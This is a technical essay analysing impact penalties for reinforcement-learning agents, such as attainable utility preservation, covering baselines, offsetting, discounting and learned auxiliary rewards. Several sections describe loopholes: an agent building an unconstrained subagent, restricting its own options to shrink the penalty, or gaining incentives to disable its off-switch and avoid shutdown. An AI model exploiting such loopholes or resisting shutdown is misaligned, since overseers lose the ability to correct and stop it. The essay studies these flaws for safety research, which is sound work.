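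Researchers disagree about what the idle future should represent. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue that it should be whatever happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent does not cause those outcomes. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. The first view makes sense for the sushi, which the person would eat whether or not the agent existed. It is less convincing for the car, because an agent that is already driving causes the crash if it lets go of the wheel.

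### Other ways to continue

The formulas don't require the predicted agent to do nothing. Armstrong defines the rollout value for any fixed policy and treats inaction as one choice among many. For a car, the obvious choice is to keep following the road. Krakovna and colleagues mention this option but note that such a policy is hard to define without referring to the task. An expert could write a safe policy for each application, but Lindner and colleagues consider this slow and not always feasible. It would also require some of the hand specification that AUP was meant to avoid.

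Lindner and colleagues propose that the rollout follow the agent's current policy after the action. The jumping agent would then land properly, and the robot would turn off the stove. The agent would still incur a penalty for a fuse that its actual plan left burning. This prediction is closer to what a designer wants to know than one that assumes either skilful rescue or complete passivity.

The difficulty with the proposal is choosing what the agent does in the other future, after the no-op. If the agent idles throughout that future, the comparison covers everything it still plans to do as well as its latest action. The penalty would count the same planned effect again at each step before it occurs, and even a no-op would incur a penalty. If the agent instead follows its current policy after the no-op, these problems disappear, but the off-switch problem can return. Suppose the policy would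 disable the switch at the second step. The agent then stays on in both futures, so disabling the switch at the first step incurs almost no penalty. The penalty would also change whenever the policy did, so training would have to stabilize both together.

Fixing any predicted behaviour for the agent creates a different loophole. In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong considers an agent that builds a second machine, a subagent, and then does nothing more. The rollout makes only the agent idle, so in the predicted futures the subagent can adjust the world to make the agent's auxiliary values match the baseline. In reality, the agent can take some harmless action to signal that it is not following the rollout policy, which leaves the subagent almost unconstrained.

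A commenter doubted that the subagent could match the values for every auxiliary reward and every rollout length unless it did nothing. Armstrong replied that this depends on how early the subagent can tell which auxiliary goal the predicted agent is about to pursue. If it can tell at once, it has to match only one value, but otherwise it must remain able to match many until it can tell. The argument assumes a very capable subagent, but the penalty does have a real limitation, because it depends on how the world would respond to an idle agent when the real agent usually isn't idle.

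Naiff and Goel suggest avoiding fixed rollouts. The agent would choose a whole policy for the next τ steps and compare its result with τ steps of inaction. A jump and its landing would count as one plan, as would lighting a stove and turning it off. Within each window, the method works like an initial inaction baseline, so the agent may undo its own effects, including some it should leave in place. Naiff and Goel think this may be acceptable over short periods, and even useful when a robot has to open a door and should close it again. They are more worried about long windows, because people may have come to rely on an old change by the time the agent reverses it. But a short window misses effects that appear after it ends.

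## Effects already under way when the baseline resets

A rollout can predict that an action will cause harm later, so the agent is penalized for taking that action. But however long and accurate the rollouts are, they give the agent no reason to prevent the harm once it has acted. The stepwise inaction baseline restarts from the current state at every step. If the agent has already started a harmful process, doing nothing lets it continue, so the coming harm becomes part of the baseline and the agent gains nothing by stopping it.

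Krakovna, posting as Vika, described this problem in July 2020 with two examples, a door and a red light.

### The open door

In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that must open the front door to go to a shop. The wind then knocks over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door. They model this as a Markov decision process with six states, in which both routes to the shop take three steps.

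With the auxiliary reward from the fuse example and a γ of 0.97, an intact vase has a value of about 33 and a broken one has a value of 0. Suppose the stepwise penalty compares these values at the end of a rollout long enough for the wind to break the vase.

When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts a broken vase, whereas staying inside would have kept it whole, so the penalty before weighting is 33. One step later, both predicted futures begin with the door open. If the agent leaves it open, the vase breaks in both, and the penalty is 0. If the agent closes it, the vase survives in that future but breaks in the other. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, so closing the door adds another penalty of 33.

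| What the agent does | Stepwise baseline, all changes | Stepwise baseline, losses only | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the door | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Then leaves it open | 0 | 0 | 33 at every step after the vase breaks |
| Or closes it | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Counting only losses makes the agent indifferent between closing the door and leaving it open. The initial inaction baseline gives it a reason to close the door, because the comparison is always with a case in which nobody left the house. This column uses no rollouts, and opening the door incurs no penalty there because the agent could still save the vase.

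Dropping the rollouts from the stepwise penalty doesn't help. Opening the door would become almost free, and closing it would still cost about 32.

### Braking at a red light

In the other example, a car has to drive along a straight road and earns a reward on arrival. Once it has accelerated, it keeps its speed, so it continues moving forward during a no-op. A pedestrian is crossing ahead of it at a red light.

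The pedestrian's death carries a weighted penalty of D, and arriving earns a reward of 1. When the car accelerates, the rollout predicts the collision, so the agent incurs D even if it is going to stop at the light. Once the car is moving, driving on is the no-op and incurs no penalty. Braking changes the outcome from a death to a survival, and under AUP the agent incurs D again for that difference.

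Ignoring discounting and minor penalties, running the light therefore scores 1 − D, stopping scores 1 − 2D, and never setting off scores 0. The agent does best to run over the pedestrian if D is below 1 and to stay parked if D is above 1. No choice of λ makes stopping at the light the best plan. If only losses are penalised, stopping also scores 1 − D, but the car arrives a step later, so discounting favours running the light.

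A commenter on the post, adamShimi, asked whether an impact measure should judge the baseline itself, since the default is sometimes what ought to happen and sometimes a killing. Krakovna gave the same answer as in the 2020 paper, that the baseline represents only what happens by default. A death that would have happened even if the agent had never been deployed is not part of its impact. This is a good defence of the initial inaction baseline, but it doesn't fit the stepwise one here, since the pedestrian is in danger only because the agent accelerated.

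Armstrong drew a different lesson from the example, arguing that impact measures need more information about meaning, since killing a pedestrian is bad and making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna answered that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo either effect, and that the measure of deviation should give more weight to killing the pedestrian. Attainable utility does this to some extent, because hitting a person removes more options than startling a bird. However, she agreed that impact measures probably need some information about meaning.

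### Why the baseline resets

The baseline resets to keep the agent from putting the vase back on the conveyor belt after rescuing it. After the reset, the rescued vase is the new default. Turner and colleagues also chose the stepwise baseline to account for people who respond to what the agent does.

A penalty based only on distance from inaction treats closing the door the same as putting the vase back, because both move the world back toward what would have happened without the agent. Whether the agent should undo an effect depends on the task. It should close the door, since opening it was only a means of getting to the shop, but it should leave the vase off the belt, since the purpose of removing it was to keep it from breaking.

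Krakovna concluded that penalizing delayed effects conflicts with avoiding harmful offsetting. A baseline that resets at every step discourages both harmful and useful offsetting, and one that never resets encourages both. The starting state baseline avoids the conflict, because at the start the door is closed and the vase is whole. But it gives the agent a reason to take the sushi away from the person about to eat it.

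Krakovna favoured the stepwise baseline in 2019, but in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP she said she no longer thought it was a good idea, though she was unsure what should replace it. Tong and colleagues still adopted it in 2025 for the original reasons, which are that it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes inaction. Both properties also contribute to the problem in the red-light example.

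### Going back to the initial baseline

Krakovna's main proposal is to use the initial inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. The reward function would specify what the agent should achieve, including that the result should last, and the penalty would cover everything else. In the conveyor-belt world, the agent would receive a reward of 1 in every state where the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for rescuing it.

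Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, observed that the single reward should make the agent push the vase off the belt and back on as often as possible. Krakovna said that an early version of the environment had produced this behaviour, and that she had prevented it by making the belt carry a returned vase out of the agent's reach.

A reward for the lasting result works only if it outweighs the penalty. With the auxiliary reward from the door example, a rescued vase differs from the broken one in the baseline by 33 at every step. A reward of 1 per step outweighs the resulting penalty only if λ is below about 0.03. With a larger λ, the agent has no reason to rescue the vase.

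Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to the proposal:

- States in which the task is complete can still contain harmful side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore them.
- Many tasks have no finished state, because the agent earns reward throughout the episode.
- An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a new reason to avoid shutdown.

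The last objection is particularly awkward for AUP, which penalizes gains in ability partly to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown.

Filan worried mainly about useful consequences that nobody can list in advance. People want a cure for cancer so that patients will live longer and do things with their lives. An agent with the initial inaction baseline could keep the world closer to that baseline by delivering something that technically met the specification but that nobody could use. Krakovna agreed that specifying all the good downstream effects would be hard, and that separating them from side effects such as a new power station's pollution might require information about human preferences.

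Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others, to decide which effects the agent may offset. The agent would have to leave alone whatever reaching the goal causes and could offset everything else. Taking the vase off the belt causes it to survive, so the agent would have to keep it intact. Being in the shop does not cause the front door to be open, so the agent could close it. The proposal needs a correct graph and a task with a distinct goal, and Lindner and colleagues regard offsetting as an unsolved problem.

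### Resetting only when a reward arrives

If a designer can't write a reward for the lasting result, Krakovna suggests a hybrid baseline. It follows an idle agent from the start of the episode, as before, but restarts from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. She stressed in the comments that the baseline must then follow an idle agent forward from that state, because comparing with the rewarded state itself would bring back the starting state baseline and the interference it causes.

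In the conveyor belt example, the agent receives its reward when it takes the vase off the belt. The vase is intact in the new baseline, so the agent has no reason to put it back on the belt. In the shop example, the agent receives no reward on the way to the shop, so the door is still closed in the baseline and the agent has a reason to close it.

The original problem returns after each reward. If the agent reaches the shop with the door open and the vase not yet broken, the baseline resets to a state where the door is already open, and the agent no longer has a reason to go home and close it. Krakovna therefore adds inaction rollouts at each reset and at the end of the episode, so that the agent is penalized for effects it has set in motion but that have not yet happened. This gives it a reason to close the door before it gets the reward, but not afterwards.

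The hybrid also requires rewards to be rare. Designers often add shaping rewards, which are small rewards for progress, to make a task easier to learn. If the agent received one at every step, the hybrid would become the stepwise baseline. On AXRP, Krakovna described a similar reset, made when the agent completes the task, as "a bit hacky".

### Restoring the Markov property

The stepwise baseline has a practical advantage over both alternatives because its penalty depends only on the previous state and the action. Standard reinforcement learning methods assume that rewards have this property, called the Markov property. The initial inaction baseline lacks it because its penalty also depends on how long the episode has lasted. Adding a clock to the state would solve this but give the agent many more states to learn about. The hybrid would also need a record of where the baseline last restarted.

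Krakovna instead proposes drawing one state at random from the idle future that begins at the start of the episode, and using it as the baseline throughout. This removes the dependence on time but can bring interference back. If the program usually draws a moment before the person eats the sushi, the baseline usually contains an uneaten dish, and the agent does better on average by taking the dish off the belt.

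Her other suggestion is to apply a single penalty at the start, by comparing a rollout of the agent's whole policy with a rollout of inaction. A commenter, Flo, objected that such a penalty depends on the complete policy, so it would do little to make standard methods easier to apply. Krakovna replied that the program could pick a random number N, run both policies for N steps and compare the resulting states. That requires a full model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout requires only predictions of what follows a no-op. An effect that takes d steps to appear counts only when N is at least d, unless the comparison itself looks further ahead, so how N is drawn sets another horizon.

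Krakovna argues in her post that a Markov version of the initial inaction baseline, combined with a good task reward, could penalize delayed effects without encouraging interference. The post includes no experiments with the hybrid or the sampled baselines.

### Choosing a better default

Changing the baseline is another way to favor braking. In the discussion under the post, adamShimi suggested comparing both braking and driving on with the current state. The pedestrian is alive now, so driving on would count as a large change and braking as a small one. Turner said he often came back to this idea but it created strong incentives to avoid shutdown. An agent that is running now and could stay running would incur a large penalty for letting anyone switch it off.

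Turner proposed training a "dumber" policy and using it in place of the no-op at each step. AUP would then improve on that policy while staying close to what that policy could attain. If the simple policy drives normally and stops at red lights, accelerating incurs a small penalty, braking incurs none, and running the light incurs a large one.

Whether this proposal works depends on how the designer trains the default policy. A policy trained only to arrive quickly would run the light as well, so hitting the pedestrian would again incur no penalty. Training it to stop requires someone to know in advance that red lights matter. Krakovna had told adamShimi that specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. The proposal makes more sense where ordinary competent behaviour is easy to demonstrate, as in driving, than where nobody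 knows what a harmless default would be.

### Paying to give up choices

Armstrong replied to Krakovna with an objection that also affects her preferred baseline. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, he calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. Such an agent is exploitable because it can lose reward to the environment and get nothing in return.

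His example is a robot on a grid with two buttons. The robot earns a task reward r the first time it stands on the blue button, which is eight steps away. The only auxiliary reward is p, earned the first time it stands on the red button. The attainable auxiliary value is pγⁿ when the red button is n steps away, so moving nearer to it or further from it incurs a penalty.

The robot starts seven steps from the red button. The short route to the blue button passes within three steps of the red one and ends seven steps from it. A detour of 46 steps stays at least seven steps from the red button but goes as far as 30 steps away. Armstrong then lets the robot block itself, as a free action, from moving south for more than 30 turns. The red button lies to the south, so the robot is penalized once for putting it out of reach. It can then walk the short route without further penalty, because while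 the block lasts, its position doesn't affect how soon it could reach the red button.

Armstrong states that blocking beats both routes, but this depends on γ. The table adds up the penalties without discounting them over time, as he does, and includes a shorter block that he doesn't consider.

| Plan | Total penalty | With γ = 0.8 | With γ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 2p(γ³ − γ⁷) | 0.60p | 0.21p |
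| Long route | 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) | 0.42p | 0.81p |
| Block for 31 turns, then short route | p(γ⁷ − γ³⁴) | 0.21p | 0.45p |
| Block for 12 turns, then short route | p(γ⁷ − γ¹⁵) | 0.17p | 0.17p |

At γ = 0.97, the long block leaves the agent worse off than walking past the button, but the argument holds with a 12-turn block. If the short route is a straight corridor, as the distances suggest, 12 turns are just enough to keep the walk free of further penalty. The agent then gains pγ³(1 − γ⁴)²(2 + γ⁴) over the unrestricted short route, which is positive for every γ between 0 and 1.

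The robot had no reason to go south, so the block doesn't hinder its real task. It only removes options from the imagined agent that the penalty uses to measure attainable value. The same trick works with the starting state and initial inaction baselines. Under these baselines, the robot incurs a penalty whenever it is nearer to the red button than it was at the start, so it gains by making sure that it can't reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

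Rohin Shah replied in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, that AUP gives the agent an ordinary Markov reward, which typically makes an agent consistent over time. The inconsistency appears only because Armstrong treats the block as outside the environment. If the state records whether the robot can move south, the penalty is again an ordinary reward that depends on the state, and the standard result applies. Shah added that the reward then depends on whether the agent has restricted itself, which designers do not want.

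Shah's reply removes the formal inconsistency, but the robot still blocks itself and walks past the button. Armstrong reached a similar conclusion in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, where he notes that restricting the actions and enlarging the state are almost equivalent descriptions. A commenter there doubted that an agent could have a free action missing from its list of possible actions, but the agent only has to lose less by blocking than it saves in penalty. Turner thought that accepting such losses might sometimes even be desirable, if the agent gained power in one narrow respect instead of in general.

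Armstrong attributed the problem to using attainable values, which depend on the best policy available to the agent, rather than to resetting the baseline. Krakovna's remedies change only the baseline, so an agent that can easily limit its own options could still lower its penalty under any of them.

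## How discounting and value learning shrink late effects

Even the one-step comparison penalizes a late harm immediately if nobody can prevent it, but the discount factor determines the size of the penalty. If a fuse burns for d steps and nobody can put it out, the penalty before weighting is γᵈ/(1−γ). With auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, this penalty cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), so a delay of d steps reduces it to a fraction γᵈ of the maximum.

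| Delay in steps | γ = 0.97 (SafeLife) | γ = 0.996 (gridworlds) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.0000002 | 0.13 |

The share halves about every 23 steps in the middle column and about every 173 steps in the right-hand one.

A late side effect can add less to the penalty than ordinary movement does. Taking a step instead of idling can change an auxiliary value by almost 1, even if the agent can step straight back. With γ at 0.97, a vase that is certain to break adds less than that to the penalty if the break is more than about 116 steps away. With γ at 0.996, the break must be nearly 1,400 steps away.

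With exact Q-values, even a tiny difference would decide between two otherwise equal actions. But learned Q-values contain errors, and a late effect is lost in practice once its contribution to the penalty is smaller than those errors. Suppose the estimated difference between acting and idling is typically wrong by 1% of the largest possible penalty. The fuse's effect then falls below the error at a delay of about 150 steps with γ at 0.97, and about 1,150 steps with γ at 0.996. Only errors in the difference matter, since errors common to both Q-values cancel.

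The absolute value in the AUP formula makes small effects even harder to detect. When the true difference is near zero, an error in either direction adds to the penalty, so random errors don't average out. If the errors are normally distributed, a true difference half as large as their standard deviation raises the average penalty by only about a fifth of that difference. A true difference a tenth as large as the standard deviation raises it by only about 4% of the difference.

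### Where 0.996 and 0.97 came from

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues varied γ for Model-free AUP, the agent that uses the one-step comparison. The agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes and then mostly followed its own policy for another 2,000.

At low γ, the agent incurred a penalty just for moving. Each state had its own random reward, and nearly all of an auxiliary value came from the few squares around the agent, so a single step changed it noticeably. For an agent that could otherwise collect close to the maximum, a step it can immediately undo changes the value by at most about γ(1−γ) of the total, which is 25% when γ is 0.5 and 0.4% when γ is 0.996.

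In the Options level, where the agent must not wedge a crate in a corner, a discount factor γ of about 0.996 worked best. Performance fell as γ came closer to 1, because the auxiliary Q-values needed more samples to learn. Turner and colleagues proved that the learning converges for any γ below 1, given unlimited exploration, but their proof also suggests why a γ near 1 makes learning harder. To guarantee that the agent's final Q-values are within ε of their true values, the proof requires the penalized reward to be within ε(1−γ)/2 of its true value. At a γ of 0.996, the error allowed in the reward is 1/500 of the error allowed in the Q-values, compared with about 1/67 at 0.97.

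The sweep is weak evidence about delay. A crate pushed into a corner is stuck immediately, and episodes lasted at most 20 steps, over which a γ of 0.996 reduces a reward's weight by only 8%. In effect, the researchers chose the γ that best separated irreversible changes from harmless movement with the training available.

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) chose a γ of 0.97 in *SafeLife 1.0* for a different reason, to help agents learn the task. Their agents earn three points for each live cell they add to a goal square and one for each red cell they remove, and they lose the same points if the change is undone. A point gained and then lost n steps later has a net discounted value of 1 − γⁿ. For n = 10, that is 0.26 when γ is 0.97 but only 0.04 when γ is 0.996. At high γ, gains and losses nearly cancel, which makes exploration difficult. At low γ, agents avoided immediate losses so strongly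 that they often got stuck standing wherever their presence kept a pattern from collapsing. A γ of 0.97 reduced both problems, though performance remained sensitive to γ, especially early in training.

Turner and colleagues used the default discount factor of 0.97 for every agent in their SafeLife study and for the auxiliary Q-network. But the reason for the default doesn't apply to that network, because its reward is the encoder's output at each step, with no points to win and lose again. The AUP formula also doesn't require the auxiliary values to share the task's discount factor, so a designer could give them a longer horizon and leave the task at 0.97.

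### Slow recovery can count almost as much as permanent loss

A short horizon also distorts the penalty for changes the agent can undo, as the bound on reversible changes makes clear. Suppose the agent can get from state s to state s′ with certainty in k₁ steps, and from s′ to s in k₂ steps. Starting from s, it could always travel to s′ and then do whatever is best there. At worst, it earns nothing on the way, so

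V(s) ≥ γᵏ¹ V(s′)

Because no value exceeds 1/(1−γ), it follows that

V(s′) − V(s) ≤ (1 − γᵏ¹) V(s′) ≤ (1 − γᵏ¹)/(1−γ)

The same argument in the other direction gives the bound with k₂. The two values therefore differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1−γ), where k is the larger of the two step counts. A change that takes k steps to undo can produce up to a fraction 1 − γᵏ of the largest possible penalty, while an irreversible loss d steps away produces a fraction γᵈ. Lowering γ raises the first fraction and reduces the second.

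In the vase example, a temporary loss comes very close to the bound. If the agent smashes the vase but could repair it in 100 steps, it loses the auxiliary reward for only those 100 steps.

| What the agent does | Penalty with γ = 0.97 | Penalty with γ = 0.996 |
|---|---|---|
| Smashes the vase for good | 32.3 | 249 |
| Smashes it, but could repair it in 100 steps | 30.8 | 82 |
| Lights a 100-step fuse that nobody can put out | 1.6 | 167 |

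With γ at 0.97, the repairable damage counts 95% as much as permanent damage and about 19 times as much as a fuse that will destroy the vase for good, so an agent forced to choose would light the fuse. With γ at 0.996, the fuse counts more than the repairable damage, as most people would want. In general, a permanent loss d steps away outweighs a loss that starts now and lasts d steps only if the effective horizon is longer than about 1.4d.

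The absolute sizes in the table also affect the choice of λ. A designer who raised γ from 0.97 to 0.996 would have to divide λ by about 8 to keep the same penalty for smashing the vase. The penalty for the fuse would then be about 14 times as large as before, and the penalty for ordinary steps about an eighth as large.

### Measures without a discount

Relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach, does not require discounting. Krakovna and colleagues define a state's reachability as the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy, where N is the number of steps needed to reach it. When γ is 1, reachability is the probability of ever reaching the state. Lighting a fuse that nobody can put out makes every state with an unlit fuse and an intact vase unreachable, so the undiscounted penalty is the same for a 10-step fuse and a 500-step one.

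The tradeoff is that the measure is no longer sensitive to time. It penalizes only irreversible changes, so an agent could leave a room in a state that would take 10,000 steps to undo and receive no penalty.

This insensitivity had an unexpected benefit in the vase world. The agent left the rescued vase off the belt when its penalty used the initial inaction baseline and the undiscounted measure and counted only losses, because taking the vase off is reversible and leaves nothing to offset. The same combination would give an agent a reason to close the front door before the wind broke a vase, since that loss is permanent. It therefore handles both cases in which preventing delayed effects conflicts with avoiding offsetting, at least when the late harm is irreversible. But like other penalties that count only losses, it let the agent disable the off-switch.

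With the stepwise baseline, the rollout average reintroduces a discount because it requires γ below 1. A fuse that the agent could still put out therefore counts less the longer it takes to burn.

Krakovna and colleagues left out undiscounted attainable utility because of convergence problems. In a task that never ends, the undiscounted total of an auxiliary reward can be infinite, and subtracting one infinite total from another gives no usable penalty. A time limit avoids this problem. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent with separate Q-functions for reward and norm violations. It recommends a γ of 1 for the violations whenever episodes are finite, so that distant but inevitable violations keep their full weight. That agent relies on an explicit set of norms, which AUP is meant to do without, but AUP could also use a γ of 1 for its auxiliary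 values in episodes of fixed length.

For tasks without an end, researchers can use the average reward per step. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) notes that under the usual assumptions this average is the same from every starting state, so an AUP penalty computed from it would always be zero. Permanent damage breaks those assumptions. If the agent can never replace a broken vase, the long-run average of the vase reward is 1 before the fuse is lit and 0 after, however long the fuse. Breaking a vase that the agent could repair in 100 steps doesn't change the average. The measure behaves much like undiscounted reachability.

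Measuring temporary losses requires a second quantity, the differential value, which adds up how far the rewards from a given state exceed or fall short of the average. By that measure, the repairable vase counts as a loss of 100, one for each step without it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) explains that differential methods typically assume something close to ergodicity, roughly that the agent can keep returning to the same states. A side effect penalty matters most where that assumption fails. The methods are also less mature, and *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) reports that only a limited number of them work with neural networks.

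A simpler option is to keep discounted values and move γ towards 1. When γ is close enough to 1, any policy that is optimal with discounting also maximizes the average reward, according to *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025). However, the values are hard to learn when γ is that high.

### How bootstrapping limits the reach of learned values

The standard Q-value update uses bootstrapping, which means it trains each estimate partly on the program's own estimates for later steps. So the estimated value of lighting a 500-step fuse depends on a chain of 500 estimates.

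Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, worked out how errors travel along such a chain. Consider a fixed policy in a world without randomness, and let Qₜ be the estimate at step t. The mismatch at that step is eₜ = Qₜ − rₜ − γQₜ₊₁, where rₜ is the reward. True values have no mismatch, so subtracting them shows that the error at step t is exactly

eₜ + γeₜ₊₁ + γ²eₜ₊₂ + …

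Training reduces the individual mismatches, and the training loss measures only those. A program can therefore have a small loss and still assign badly wrong values to the states far from the outcome, where the agent decides whether to take the action that leads to it.

How large the total error grows depends on whether the mismatches cancel. Suppose each mismatch is typically 0.1, a tenth of the largest reward. If the mismatches are independent, the total levels off at 0.1/√(1−γ²), which is about 0.4 with γ at 0.97 and 1.1 with γ at 0.996. If they all have the same sign, the total can reach 0.1/(1−γ), which is 3.3 and 25 for the same two values of γ. The table gives the delay after which the penalty for a fuse that nobody can put out drops below these errors.

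| Mismatches of 0.1 per step | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.996 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 144 steps | 1,350 steps |
| All with the same sign | 76 steps | 575 steps |

AUP subtracts one Q-value from another, so some of the error cancels. But a future with a burning fuse passes through different states than one without it, and the mismatches in those states may differ.

These figures imply that raising γ always helps, but only if the mismatches stay equally small as the horizon grows, and experiments suggest that this is optimistic. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) built a task like a combination lock, with up to 4,096 states in a row. The right action moves the agent forward one state and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared one-step bootstrapping with a version that adds up 64 observed rewards before using an estimate, which makes the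 chain of estimates 64 times shorter. The two had similar training errors, but the one-step values were much less accurate, and their error grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning rates helped little or not at all. The same pattern appeared in simulated robot tasks, where some standard methods still failed with a billion recorded steps.

Summing many observed rewards can also distort the value estimate. If the recorded agent made mistakes during those steps, the estimate includes their consequences and no longer describes an agent acting as well as possible. When Xu and colleagues added occasional wrong actions to the combination lock data, the 64-step method's errors rose sharply.

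This bias could make the AUP penalty count some preventable losses when the auxiliary policy is poorly trained. The one-step comparison normally misses the lighting of a fuse that the agent could still put out. But if the recorded agent walked past the burning fuse, the observed rewards include the broken vase, so the learned value of lighting the fuse falls. The SafeLife auxiliary network was somewhat exposed to this bias. Turner and colleagues trained it with a modified form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns from its current policy's behaviour and blends rewards over several steps. With their settings, each further step has 0.92 times the weight of the one before, so observed rewards contribute directly over roughly 13 steps. A designer could hardly rely on this effect, because better training would remove it.

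### Recent work on longer horizons

Methods for learning values over long horizons have improved considerably. Xu and colleagues' method keeps adding observed rewards past a recorded action only if it currently estimates that action's value to be at least as high as that of the best of several alternatives sampled from a model of the recorded behaviour. Otherwise it uses the one-step estimate. On robot manipulation tasks lasting 1,000 to 5,000 steps, they combined this rule with 25-step blocks of actions and a γ of 0.9999. The agents succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 53% for the better of two methods that always added up a fixed number of rewards. At that γ, a 500-step delay would leave 95% of the largest possible penalty.

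The gain came from leaving out the recorded actions that would have spoiled an estimate, not from longer sums. In a separate set of tasks, 77% of the training targets used a single step and none used more than six.

Other researchers train agents with several discount factors at once. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten sets of values with horizons from 2 steps to infinity, plus a small network that weights them according to the state. The best single horizon was 16 to 32 steps for collecting scattered rewards, and 128 steps for a task with a distant, time-limited prize. The network often learned to give more weight to the horizons that worked, but on the last task it gave more weight to worse ones in five runs.

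*Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) instead shifts weight towards long horizons when one action looks clearly best and towards short ones when the choice is unclear. On MountainCar, a standard test with delayed reward, its agent needed 6% fewer steps over training than the best agent with a fixed discount. A side effect penalty would probably need a different rule, because late harms tend to produce small, uncertain differences in value, and this rule would shorten the horizon in those cases.

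A penalty could combine several horizons. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) approximates other forms of discounting, such as hyperbolic discounting, with a weighted sum of exponentially discounted values. In AUP, such a sum would let late effects fade more slowly than any short horizon allows. A designer could also compare the penalties at each discount factor to tell a permanent loss that lies ahead from a temporary one that has already begun. The 100-step fuse produces a small share of the largest penalty at γ = 0.97 and a large share at γ = 0.996, while damage that takes 100 steps to repair produces a large share at 0.97 and a small one at 0.996.

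Raising γ also makes the values much larger, and most of that growth is the same for every state. With an average auxiliary reward of 0.5, this common part is about 17 at γ = 0.97 and 125 at 0.996, while an ordinary step still changes the value by less than 1. *Reward Centering* (2024) removes the common part by subtracting the average reward from each reward before learning. In a task that never ends, this leaves the AUP differences unchanged, so the network could focus on learning the differences that the penalty uses. Centering would not suit the 2019 version of AUP, which divides by the total auxiliary value, because that total could then be zero or negative. For SafeLife, Turner and colleagues similarly suggested learning the advantage of each action over inaction directly instead of subtracting two separate Q-values.

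None of these long-horizon studies applied its method to auxiliary values in a side effect penalty. A recent descendant of AUP, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ during use to control the long-run rate of bad outcomes. How late an effect can occur and still count depends on the scoring function.

The new learning methods would be fairly simple to apply to auxiliary rewards, which work like any other reward. Choosing the horizon would be harder. Samiei and colleagues could tell which discount factors worked by how much reward their agents collected. But if nobody thought to include the vase in the task reward, that reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks, so tuning the discount factor on task performance could lead back to 0.97.

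## What learned observation features let the penalty see

In SafeLife, a trained encoder computes the auxiliary reward from a picture of the level. An effect that never changes this reward doesn't change how much of it the agent can attain, so the effect isn't penalized, however soon it happens. A late effect can therefore escape the penalty for a reason unrelated to discounting.

### From random steps to a penalty

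Turner and colleagues first had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and recorded pictures of the game. By default they used eight levels, so each supplied 12,500 pictures. They shrank every picture by averaging neighbouring pixels, converted it to greyscale, and trained an encoder to compress the result to a single number.

That number became the auxiliary reward. For the next million steps, an auxiliary agent learned to maximize it, and a Q-network learned to predict how much of it each action would lead to. The researchers then froze the Q-network and trained a new agent on the actual task for 3.9 million steps. They gradually raised the penalty's weight, λ, from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent penalized heavily from the start may learn to do nothing.

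Only the encoder works from the small grey pictures. The Q-network and the task agent receive the game's internal representation, which distinguishes the types of cell. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) points out that an agent that learns its behaviour entirely from compressed codes can't use anything the codes omit. In SafeLife, the compression limits only what the auxiliary reward measures. The Q-network can still use a detail that the encoder drops to predict a later change that the encoder keeps.

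### What a one-number code keeps

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a picture into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture. SafeLife's version is a variational autoencoder, which also keeps the codes close to a standard distribution. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) notes that this kind of training rewards encoding anything that helps reproduce the input, including noise.

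The encoder reduces each picture to one number, so it keeps whatever most reduces the error across all the recorded pictures. A green pattern of four cells fills only 0.64% of the agent's 625-cell view, while a single step by the agent shifts the whole picture because the view is centred on the agent. The number therefore probably depends more on the level's layout or the agent's position than on whether a small pattern has survived. Converting colours to brightness also loses information, so the picture hardly changes if a yellow cell replaces a green one of similar brightness.

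Experiments elsewhere suggest that small signals easily get lost. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) built artificial observations from two numbers that responded to actions and 100 that were pure noise. An encoder trained only for reconstruction recovered the two useful numbers only when the code was nearly as large as the observation. *TaskSense* (2026) reports a similar problem with images. Agents do substantially worse when the relevant objects occupy a small part of the picture.

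### What random exploration leaves out

The encoder learns from changes in the recorded pictures. A random agent will break plenty of patterns, since walking past one can disturb it, but it will hardly ever carry out a long, purposeful sequence of actions. SafeLife offers nine actions: four moves, four that create or destroy a neighbouring cell, and the no-op. A random agent performs any particular sequence of six about once in 531,441 attempts, so 100,000 steps have roughly a one-in-six chance of including it, and the agent would also have to start in the right place. A skilled agent might perform the same sequence in every episode.

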